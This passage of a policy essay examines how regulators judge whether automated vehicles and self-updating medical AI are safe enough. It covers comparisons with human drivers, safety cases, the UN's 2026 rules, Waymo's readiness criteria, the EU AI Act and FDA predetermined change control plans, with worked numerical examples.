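| All drivers in the country | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 30% lower |
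| Sober and attentive drivers in the country | 9,500 | 7,000 | 0.74 | 5% lower |
| Drivers of new cars on the fleet's own roads | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 17% higher |

A company could truthfully advertise that its self-driving taxis are 30% safer than human drivers. The taxis would narrowly pass if a regulator compared them with sober, attentive drivers, but they would fail if it compared them with people driving new cars on the same roads.

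The result gets worse for the taxis if the regulator makes both adjustments at once. In the table, impaired and distracted drivers account for 5% of the miles and 30% of the crashes. If the same shares hold for drivers of new cars on the fleet's roads, the sober, attentive ones crash about 0.44 times per million miles, and the taxis crash 58% more often.

Differences of this size are realistic. Koopman and Widen report that the most dangerous type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The car matters too, because newer cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, which can stop the car when the driver fails to react. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet of automated cars that has 10% fewer deaths than human-driven traffic, entirely because of automatic braking. The computer drives worse than a person would in the same car, but automatic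 braking masks the difference. They call this a "risk subsidy".

They cite a study by Goodall that may show a real case of the subsidy. Goodall estimated that early users of one human-supervised automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with it on than off. Even with the feature on, the cars reportedly had a much better record than American cars in general.

The right row of the table depends on what the regulator wants to know. To find out whether the taxis will reduce injuries in the city, it should compare them with whatever their passengers would otherwise have used, even if that is a twelve-year-old car. To find out whether the computer is a good driver, it should compare the computer with a good human driver in an equally good car.

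The British Act includes both questions, so the same table could support a yes to the first and a no to the second. The draft principle on human data rules out the first row, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and calls for comparable locations. It doesn't specify whether "circumstances" include the age of the car, which could determine whether the taxis pass in this example.

### Comparing a machine with an older machine

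A regulator can also compare a new system with the one it replaces instead of with a human. French railways have long used a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists it alongside positive risk balance as a way to judge an automated car's estimated risk.

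"Globally" here means "overall". If a city replaces an old metro line with a driverless one, GAMAB allows the new trains to injure more people at the doors as long as they reduce other harm by at least as much, for example through fewer collisions. A positive risk balance allows the same kind of trade-off.

GAMAB is stricter than a positive risk balance for a system that keeps changing. Suppose version 11 of a driving system has 0.40 injury crashes per million miles, version 12 has 0.60 and careful human drivers have 0.74. Version 12 has a positive risk balance because it is safer than the human drivers, even though its crash rate is 50% higher than version 11's. The company could not release version 12 under GAMAB if version 11 is treated as the existing system.

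The FDA uses a similar comparison for most of the medical devices it reviews before sale. For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

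A company can compare a new device with a predicate, a similar device already on the market, only if a suitable one exists. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, had none, so the FDA authorised it through a separate route for novel devices. A company with a rival program can now use IDx-DR as its predicate.

Equivalence saves companies from proving everything again for each small improvement, but a new device can inherit the weaknesses of an old one. Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose regulators treat a program as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If five successive programs each use the full allowance, sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%, even though each drop looks harmless by itself. A regulator can prevent this by also comparing each new program with the first one.

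### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen accept that an automated car should have a positive risk balance, but they do not consider this sufficient, partly because an average can improve while some people become worse off. They quote a researcher's example of automated vehicles that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The net saving is 900 lives, but pedestrians face more risk so that people in cars can be safer, and many of those pedestrians will never ride in one of these vehicles.

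A fall in total casualties could easily leave most of the people at risk worse off. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that in 2019 the city had 575 deaths and serious injuries among car occupants and 3,147 among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If automated cars had prevented all 575, an 18% rise in the second group would have cancelled out the gain. A smaller rise would have meant fewer casualties overall but more among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

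One reply is to require a positive balance for each group of road users as well as overall. The German Ethics Commission reasoned similarly about programming cars for unavoidable crashes. It thought a program that minimises the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally, and compared this with vaccination. Nobody knows in advance who will suffer a rare side effect, so everyone has reason to want the vaccine. Pedestrians would have no such reason to want a car that was safer only for its passengers.

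The UK's sixth draft principle also addresses this objection, though less strongly. It says that automated vehicles should improve road safety for all, including by "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That wording appears to allow a proportionate increase, and the draft doesn't explain what would count as proportionate.

Earlier promises were firmer. According to a briefing by PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, the government's notes on the Bill described a principle meant to ensure that automated vehicles do not adversely affect vulnerable road users. The Law Commissions wanted no existing group to face greater risks than it does now. The consultation paper also says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. Ministers could act on that statement by deleting the word "disproportionate".

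Regulators have a practical reason to allow some flexibility. A fleet with 70 injury crashes might have had only seven that involved cyclists, too few to distinguish a 20% increase in risk from bad luck. A regulator who insisted on proof that no group was worse off might never approve anything. This justifies accepting some uncertainty about whether cyclists are worse off, but not a known increase in their risk.

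Koopman and Widen's other main objection concerns driving that would be negligent in a person. They imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer had invited them to do. A human driver who did this could face prosecution, and a good record would not be a defence. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold the computer to the same standard of care as a person, with the manufacturer responsible for its failures.

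A defender of positive risk balance can answer that the comparison with a criminal trial is misleading. A court decides whether to blame someone, while a regulator decides whether to allow a product that will affect thousands of people. If a system halves road deaths but some of the remaining deaths seem to result from negligence, banning it would lead to more deaths than allowing it. This seems right as an argument against a ban, but it doesn't excuse the manufacturer from fixing the fault.

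The careful and competent standard deals with this objection better than a comparison of averages because it applies to how a vehicle behaves. A vehicle that runs red lights breaks the first of the UK's draft principles, to obey traffic law, even if its fleet has an excellent record. The Law Commissions proposed letting the regulator impose civil penalties for such breaches and order improvements. The regulator would not normally withdraw authorisation while the fleet still met the overall standard, unless there was evidence that similar incidents would push the fleet below it.

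This is a sensible compromise, provided that manufacturers correct faults quickly. Convicting one driver for running a red light does little to stop the next, but a manufacturer may be able to correct the same mistake in every car with a single update. If it knows about the fault and doesn't fix it, the lives its cars have saved elsewhere are a poor excuse.

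## The view that safety should be judged case by case, without a number

Fixed limits and comparisons with human drivers both require knowing how often a new machine causes harm, which nobody knows before launch. British traffic kills only four or five people per billion miles. A company that tested 100 cars for 100 miles a day each would need more than 50 years to cover the distance in which human drivers cause one death on average, and even then a difference of one death would be weak evidence. People who favour case-by-case judgment conclude that a regulator who insists on a rate will get a figure based mostly on assumptions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) says that "safe enough" is "not just a number, it is an argument". On this view, the company should instead explain why it thinks the car is safe, with evidence for each step, and the regulator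 should look for flaws in that explanation.

A single number also gives companies a reason to aim at the number instead of at safety. Suppose a regulator allows one injury crash per million miles. A company can meet the limit by sending empty taxis up and down a quiet motorway at night, which adds miles but hardly any crashes. It can also program its taxis to stop whenever the software's confidence is low. A taxi stopped in the middle of a junction seldom injures anybody, but it may delay an ambulance. The regulator could add limits for stopping, for city streets and for any loopholes companies find later, but it would then have to weigh many measures against each other, much as it would in judging each case on its merits.

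Engineers also know useful things that a crash rate leaves out, such as that low sun blinds a particular camera. Near misses are useful too, because they are much more common than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible warning signs, using driving records that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an online catalogue of documents on vehicle rules, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous on this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Following distances are hard to convert into deaths per mile, so such evidence is easier to use in an argument about safety than in a rate.

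### How a safety case works

Such an argument usually takes the form of a safety case. A safety case has a main claim, such as "this vehicle poses no unreasonable risk on these roads", along with narrower claims that support it, evidence for each narrower claim, and an argument for why together they establish the main one.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital at up to 30 km/h. One of its narrower claims is that if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the shuttle will stop in time whenever a careful driver could have. The company argues that the shuttle reacts faster than a driver. At 30 km/h, an alert driver travels about 8 metres in the second it takes to react, then 5 more while braking on a dry road. The shuttle reacts in 0.3 seconds, so it stops in about 7.5 metres instead of 13. As evidence, the company offers track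 tests with a dummy, simulations of other speeds and distances, and brake inspection records.

A reviewer might then ask about rain. On a wet road the braking distance could rise to nearly 9 metres, so the shuttle would need about 11 to stop. A careful driver would have slowed to 20 km/h in the rain and could stop in under 10. If a pedestrian stepped out 10 metres ahead, the careful driver would stop in time and the shuttle would not. The company ran its track tests in dry weather, so its evidence doesn't cover wet roads. The company can slow the shuttle in the wet or exclude rain from its operating conditions. The reviewer has found a real danger without crash data, which is the main attraction of the method.

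It is harder to show that no danger has been left out. Op den Camp and de Gelder want the company to show that its test scenarios cover its operating conditions, and to study how far a collision is preventable in each scenario. No list of scenarios can be complete, so *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring these arguments, also requires enough confidence that unknown scenarios will not push the risk above the accepted level. It combines limits for particular scenarios with "global" limits, which apply statistics to the vehicle's overall performance. A safety case may therefore contain many numbers. Supporters of case-by-case judgment object to a general figure that a regulator sets in advance for everybody.

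### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two regulations for fully autonomous driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, from UN News, called them the first global regulations of their kind. The two texts fall under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to *ADS* (2026), UNECE's record of the proceedings, twelve parties voted for Regulation No. 26, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

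Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the treaty six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Under the other treaty, each country decides how much of the global regulation to put into its own law.

Under both texts, a manufacturer has to show that its system is "free from unreasonable risk". It must run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and dealing with dangers throughout the vehicle's life. It must test on tracks, on public roads and in simulation, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to trust. It then uses the results in a safety case. Once the vehicles are in service, it has to monitor them, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities.

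Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, found general performance requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative ones. Presenting both drafts in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer must also describe the roads, speeds and weather its system can handle. This requirement addresses a weakness Nolte and colleagues found in the older UN Regulation 157, which did not tie its acceptance criteria to particular operating conditions.

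International associations of carmakers and suppliers welcomed the flexibility. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, supported adoption but objected that the standard of a "competent and careful human driver" lacks objective measurement criteria. American law requires vehicle standards to be objective so that a company can tell for itself whether its cars comply. The alliance also complained that the draft had no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a company might never know when it could stop testing.

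The complaint is fair. A vague standard can hurt a cautious company as well as the public, because the cautious company keeps testing while a careless competitor persuades itself it has done enough.

### "Competent and careful" in the manufacturer's own words

The UN's draft guidance leaves much of the interpretation to manufacturers. In May 2026 Britain proposed, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the "competent and careful" standard, taking account of national differences. Another draft of the passage, summarised in the same document, adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that no single approach is presumed better.

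Both drafts describe two broad approaches. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, such as one based on the crash records of sober and attentive people, or show that the system behaves as a careful driver would, for example by keeping its distance and slowing down near schools. The same car could pass one test and fail the other, so if the manufacturer chooses the test, it will presumably choose the one its car passes. A car with very fast reactions, for example, might seldom crash even though it follows other traffic much too closely, and so pass the first test but fail the second.

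The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Why Britain rejected a numerical target

When the Department for Transport drafted its safety principles, it considered suggestions that automated vehicles should have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. It rejected a numerical target in June 2026, mainly because driverless vehicles had covered too few miles in Britain. The country has no large driverless fleet, and the department expects its trials to be too small and too local to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term.

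The records of human driving have gaps as well. A fair comparison needs local figures, but it can be difficult to collect enough of them. Some police forces have also had trouble recording collisions, which the department thinks hardly affects national trends but makes local comparisons unreliable. The minister also has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has built up a collision record on British roads.

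These are good reasons not to make a company prove a rate before launch, but they are weaker reasons for having no target at all. The Automated Vehicles Act already requires the transport secretary to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform. The department says the report will cover whether they are as safe as careful drivers and whether they are making the roads safer. Both questions will be hard to answer without collision figures and something to compare them with.

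In January 2026, the government also set a general road safety target of cutting the number of people killed or seriously injured on British roads by 65% by 2035. Those results will also arrive late, and the police records they rely on have the same faults. The department could set a similar target for automated vehicles and check progress every year, while still judging each application on its evidence.

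### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). The company applies them before major software updates and before it expands to a new area or type of vehicle.

Several criteria involve measurement. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares how its system handles conflicts that other road users start with a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It grades the scenarios in groups, each with a minimum passing score, so a good result in one scenario can offset a poor result in another. Under a separate criterion, Waymo compares the system's predicted crash rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human rate. The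 prediction is based on real events and simulations of how near misses might have ended.

Other criteria depend more on judgment. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo staff examine notable events from all the tests together. For the most serious crashes, they consider how often they still discover new kinds of dangerous situation. If new ones keep turning up, many more probably remain. Waymo also sets target rates for taxis that stop improperly or get stranded, which would catch a system that avoided crashes by refusing to move. The remaining criteria, listed in the journal version of the same work (Favaro, 2026), include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and field safety.

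Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method can cover everything, and that such different risks cannot currently be added up into one figure. People therefore have to weigh the results. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a steering committee and a Safety Board help ensure that the remaining risk is in line with "pre-specified targets".

Waymo uses numerical targets, but Favarò and colleagues leave them out of their paper. They say that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks after settling what to measure, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its own. An outsider who reads only the criteria can learn what Waymo examines but not how good the results have to be.

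### The EU's rules for AI in general

The EU leaves the level of acceptable risk to developers in much of its AI law. Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as programs that screen job applicants, requires the developer to reduce risks until the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who decides. In practice the developer usually decides, because it runs the risk assessment and, for many kinds of high-risk system, certifies its own compliance.

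Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, developers of the most advanced models define their own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them and send them to the EU's AI Office. A developer that signs the code commits to staying within its own criteria, but a competitor may choose looser ones.

### Who decides, and who can check?

*Risk Management Core* (2023), which sets out a vocabulary for risk in automated driving, treats risk as unreasonable when it exceeds a level that someone has defined as acceptable. On that definition, a regulator who declines to publish a level has either left someone else to set it or kept it private.

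Under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer argues that its system is safe and an approval authority decides whether to accept the argument. Countries in the treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to whichever authority it expects to be easiest to convince. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of authorities would also apply in countries that recognise another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country could therefore admit cars based on an argument that none of its own officials are qualified to assess.

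Even qualified people can be too easily convinced. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A company that has spent billions on a driving system has at least as much reason to assume from the start that its system is safe.

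Machine learning makes this problem worse. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider changes for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that people cannot easily see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. In the shuttle example, the reviewer could question the reaction time and the speed in rain separately. An end-to-end model may have no separate steps to question, so its safety case has to depend mainly on test results, which brings back the problem of measuring rare harms that the argument was supposed to avoid.

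Outsiders have less information than the approval authority. Suppose a company requires a score of 95 in its cycling scenarios in 2027, then lowers it to 90 in 2029 because a competitor is expanding. Its published criteria could stay the same if they require a minimum passing score without giving the number. The public would notice if a regulator loosened a published limit in this way.

People can still monitor what happens on the road. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test will come from operational experience. But a lower safety standard shows up in crash records only after it has hurt enough people for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

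Published numbers are less firm than they look, as supporters of case-by-case judgment can point out. The EU lets manufacturers replace its figure for driverless vehicles with another measure, and the British limits leave most decisions to an inspector's judgment. But this is no reason for a company to keep its own thresholds private. AAMVA (2026), an association of American motor vehicle administrators, wants independent reviewers to examine safety cases and companies to publish summaries, with regular updates based on data from the road. The summaries would need to include the passing scores, the human benchmark and a record of any changes to either. Carmakers worry about confidentiality, but a passing score reveals far less about a company's software than the safety case it already has to show the regulator.

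## Two views of learning after approval: freeze and re-approve, or approve the changes in advance

A safety case describes one version of a system, so a regulator has to decide what happens when the maker changes it. The traditional approach is to freeze the software. People may use only the approved version, and the maker needs new approval for any important change. The alternative, which American medical regulators have developed furthest, is to approve the product along with a list of future changes and the test each change must pass. The maker can then make those changes without asking again.

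### Freeze, test and approve again

The argument for freezing is that a test result is evidence only about the version tested. A retrained driving model may brake earlier for cyclists and later for pushchairs, and nobody can work that out from the old results. Freezing also helps investigators after a crash, because they can load the same version, replay the sensor recordings and see whether it makes the same mistake. If the car had been learning until the crash, they could do this only if it had stored a copy of its settings.

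UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, applies this idea to road vehicles. A carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update management system. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects anything an authority has approved. If the update only rearranges the radio menu, the carmaker can send it out. If it changes the braking in a way that affects the approval, the carmaker must return to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

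Software that matters for approval has an identification number, which the carmaker must change whenever an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the paperwork. If an update fails halfway, the car must be able to go back to the previous version or reach a safe state.

The regulation therefore relies on the carmaker to decide which updates matter. This is fairly easy in a conventional car, because engineers know which code controls the brakes. It is much harder if one large model does all the driving, since any retraining could affect the braking. The carmaker then has to treat every retraining as important or find a test that shows when one isn't.

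### The UN discussions of AI in vehicles

In September 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed cars that learn during use. The international carmakers' association, OICA, supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs approval under Regulation No. 156 before deployment if it is relevant to a vehicle's approval, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). OICA's support is significant because its members would have to pay for the approvals and wait for them. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency said developers would need to freeze and test such software first. The American expert questioned whether AI needed regulation at all.

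The UN forum that oversees vehicle rules adopted a looser, non-binding statement in June 2024. Under UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), AI updates must not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. The document began as a draft resolution, but the working party renamed it guidance because the text was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse even the guidance, since it would have to keep changing with the technology. The carmakers wanted it endorsed so they had something to build on.

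A separate UN group on AI is still at an early stage. In January 2026 it reported progress on definitions and a collection of use cases, and it was about to review its terms of reference, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). Canada's representative urged the experts not to treat the subject as ready for regulation. For now, a carmaker that wants to retrain its driving model has to follow an international rule written for software updates in general.

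Two sets of rules in Europe leave room for cars that keep learning. Germany's Ethics Commission would allow such cars only if the learning made them safer and didn't undermine the commission's other rules. One of those rules forbids a car to distinguish between people by age or sex in an unavoidable crash, so a car must not learn to do so. The commission also suggested that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of traffic scenarios and use it to develop common standards and acceptance tests. But it didn't specify how often a car should be tested, and a car that changes every day could fail a test it passed a few days earlier.

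The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles uses software identification numbers much like those in Regulation No. 156. It requires manufacturers to describe any continuous learning algorithms, so it doesn't assume that the software is frozen. But manufacturers must also show that the system will be free of unreasonable risk for as long as it is available on the vehicle, which for a car that keeps learning means providing evidence about software versions that don't exist yet.

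### Approving the changes in advance

The case for approving changes in advance rests partly on how often makers want to change their products. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 medical devices of all kinds through its strictest route, and makers had submitted 53,315 supplements, or about 32 per device. Supplements are the applications required for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness. Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. Meanwhile, a locked program may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients, even though its maker may already have the data to correct it.

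In 2019, the FDA proposed letting a maker submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. If the FDA authorises both, the maker may carry out the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance. It keeps the three-part plan from the December 2024 version, which explains each part in detail.

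The plan begins with a description of modifications. The FDA wants this to be a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, with a reason for each. A maker might retrain the program on more data of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or improve it for a group of patients for whom it had too little data. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. A maker can't use the plan to turn a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions into an app for patients, because use by people without medical training would bring new risks.

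The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- how the maker will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data;
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the program may change;
- how the maker will test the new version, including the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria;
- how it will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results.

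The acceptance criteria are thresholds like those for a new device, except that the maker applies them. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, partly to prevent a gradual loss of performance across several updates. If a version fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out, and may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

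The last part is the impact assessment, in which the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol would control those risks. The maker also has to consider the changes in combination. For example, retraining a program and connecting it to a new scanner might each be harmless alone, but the retrained program might perform badly on the new scanner's images.

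The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application. If the FDA isn't satisfied with the plan, it can authorise the device without it. A maker that later wants to change the plan will usually need a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law. The FDA can then go to court to have the product seized or its sale stopped.

The law also limits how far other companies can benefit from unreviewed changes. A company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan.

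### Retraining an X-ray program

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill the patient, so the program moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker plans to retrain it on new images to catch more misplaced tubes. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the ones below are invented.

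Suppose the original program has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%. The maker sets aside 2,500 X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Radiologists have confirmed that 500 of the X-rays show a misplaced tube and 2,000 show a correctly placed one. The engineers who retrain the program never see these X-rays.

The plan sets floors of 85% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity. A new version passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above the floor on both measures. Otherwise the maker rejects the update and hospitals keep the version they have. The table shows how three retrained versions would fare.

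| Version | Misplaced tubes caught (of 500) | Lower end, sensitivity | Correct tubes cleared (of 2,000) | Lower end, specificity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 (90%) | 87.1% | 1,820 (91%) | 89.7% | Release |
| B | 435 (87%) | 83.8% | 1,820 (91%) | 89.7% | Reject |
| C | 475 (95%) | 92.7% | 1,700 (85%) | 83.4% | Reject |

Version B fails although its measured sensitivity is above the floor, because 500 cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. The maker could have released it under a rule based on the best estimate, like the one IDx-DR passed. Version C catches the most misplaced tubes, but it also flags 300 correctly placed ones, compared with about 200 for the original program. Those false alarms would push other urgent X-rays down the queue.

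In the FDA's example, the maker also finds that it can train the program to detect a collapsed lung just as accurately. That change isn't in the plan, so the maker has to submit a new application however good the results are.

### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves without a person approving each change. The agency is willing to consider plans for such devices, but it regards them as more complex and advises makers to discuss them with its staff before applying. It suggests that the plan limit how far the automatic updates can go. For the X-ray program, the plan might let the software adjust its alarm threshold only within a certain range. This approach is much narrower than general permission for a device to learn by itself, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance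 monitoring* also points out.

A plan may also allow different versions at different hospitals. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a separate version, and the instructions at each hospital must describe the version in use there. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The maker can install the new version at those sites if it passes the tests in the plan. In a variant of the example, the maker has to establish the correct answers for the test by a different method from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application even though the plan listed the change.

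Local versions make testing harder. A test set that represents patients across the country may reveal little about a version tuned for one hospital, and a single hospital may not have enough cases for a precise test. If the X-ray maker had only 50 cases of misplaced tubes from one site and the program caught 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 79% to 96%. The update would fail the 85% floor despite a measured sensitivity of 90%.

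### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change plan. For version 2, its maker, IMVARIA, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 caught 37 of the 83, up from 34 with version 1, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Neither improvement was large enough to rule out chance.

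The maker only had to show that version 2's sensitivity and specificity had each fallen by less than ten percentage points, the plan's non-inferiority margin. It did so comfortably, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. But the margin is generous for a program that catches only 41% of cases. A true loss of nearly ten points would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 catches. Sensitivity also had to be above 30%, the same minimum as for the original device, but that would not have prevented such a loss.

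The maker reused the 300 patients from the main study of version 1. This makes the comparison between versions more precise because each patient serves as their own control. But the study's data are from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show whether either version still works on the patients hospitals see today, whose scans may come from newer machines.

### Few makers have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) used FDA databases to identify 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a change plan, as Eglovitch reported. The public could find a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, user notification arrangements for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%.

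Dabek and colleagues attribute the small number of makers with plans to "unidentified barriers". They found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Timing is probably part of the reason, because the FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023 and didn't issue final guidance until December 2024, when many of the devices in the sample were already on sale. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025.

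Another possible reason is that a maker has to know what it wants to change before the product goes on sale. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, point out that this is often impossible for innovative AI devices. They add that American experience shows that a plan's value depends heavily on what the regulator will accept. If the FDA allows only small, predictable changes, a company may reasonably decide that writing the plan would cost more than it saves.

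### The EU's rules on learning systems

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. The developer of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". But changes that the developer determined in advance don't count as substantial if the first assessment and its technical documentation covered them. A developer could therefore describe a retraining procedure like the one for the X-ray program and then retrain the system without a new assessment.

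*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a description must be, and that its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. The EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the subject in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A developer that guesses wrongly could find that an update it considered routine needed a full assessment.

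The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from data that its own decisions have shaped. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. Suppose a hospital program overestimates how common sepsis is on one ward. Doctors order more tests there and find more cases, including mild ones that they would have missed elsewhere. The program then trains on those records, which seem to confirm its estimate. A test on held-back data may not reveal the problem, because the same loop may have distorted the test data.

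The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* describes an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market that lasts until their design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason not to update an old system, even if the update would make it safer.

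In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the medical device law itself. Freyer and colleagues support the idea, since makers now often sell a static model to avoid the cost of reassessment. But they think such plans can't accommodate systems with open-ended learning, because nobody can list the changes beforehand.

The Act has little direct effect on cars, which it leaves to the EU's vehicle approval laws. It amends those laws, as the title page of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements, including the one on feedback loops. The exception for changes determined in advance is in a different part of the Act, so a carmaker can't use it to avoid a new approval.

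### Delayed fixes and trust in the maker

Supporters of advance approval have a strong objection to freezing: people can be hurt while a safety fix waits for approval. Suppose 10,000 driverless cars each cover 1,000 miles a week, and a software fault injures one person for every five million miles, or two people a week. If the company has already tested a correction and the authority takes another 13 weeks to approve it, 26 more people will be injured. The authority may also never hear about smaller improvements that the company decides are not worth an application.

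A regulator can reduce this harm without giving up prior approval. It can review urgent corrections first, and in the meantime the company can keep its cars off the roads where the fault occurs. Some changes, such as the smaller speed margin for Tesla's system, need little testing. But many corrections involve retraining, and a new version that fixes one fault may introduce another. The regulator then has to choose between leaving a known fault in place for the 13 weeks of review and releasing a correction with a new fault that the review might have found.

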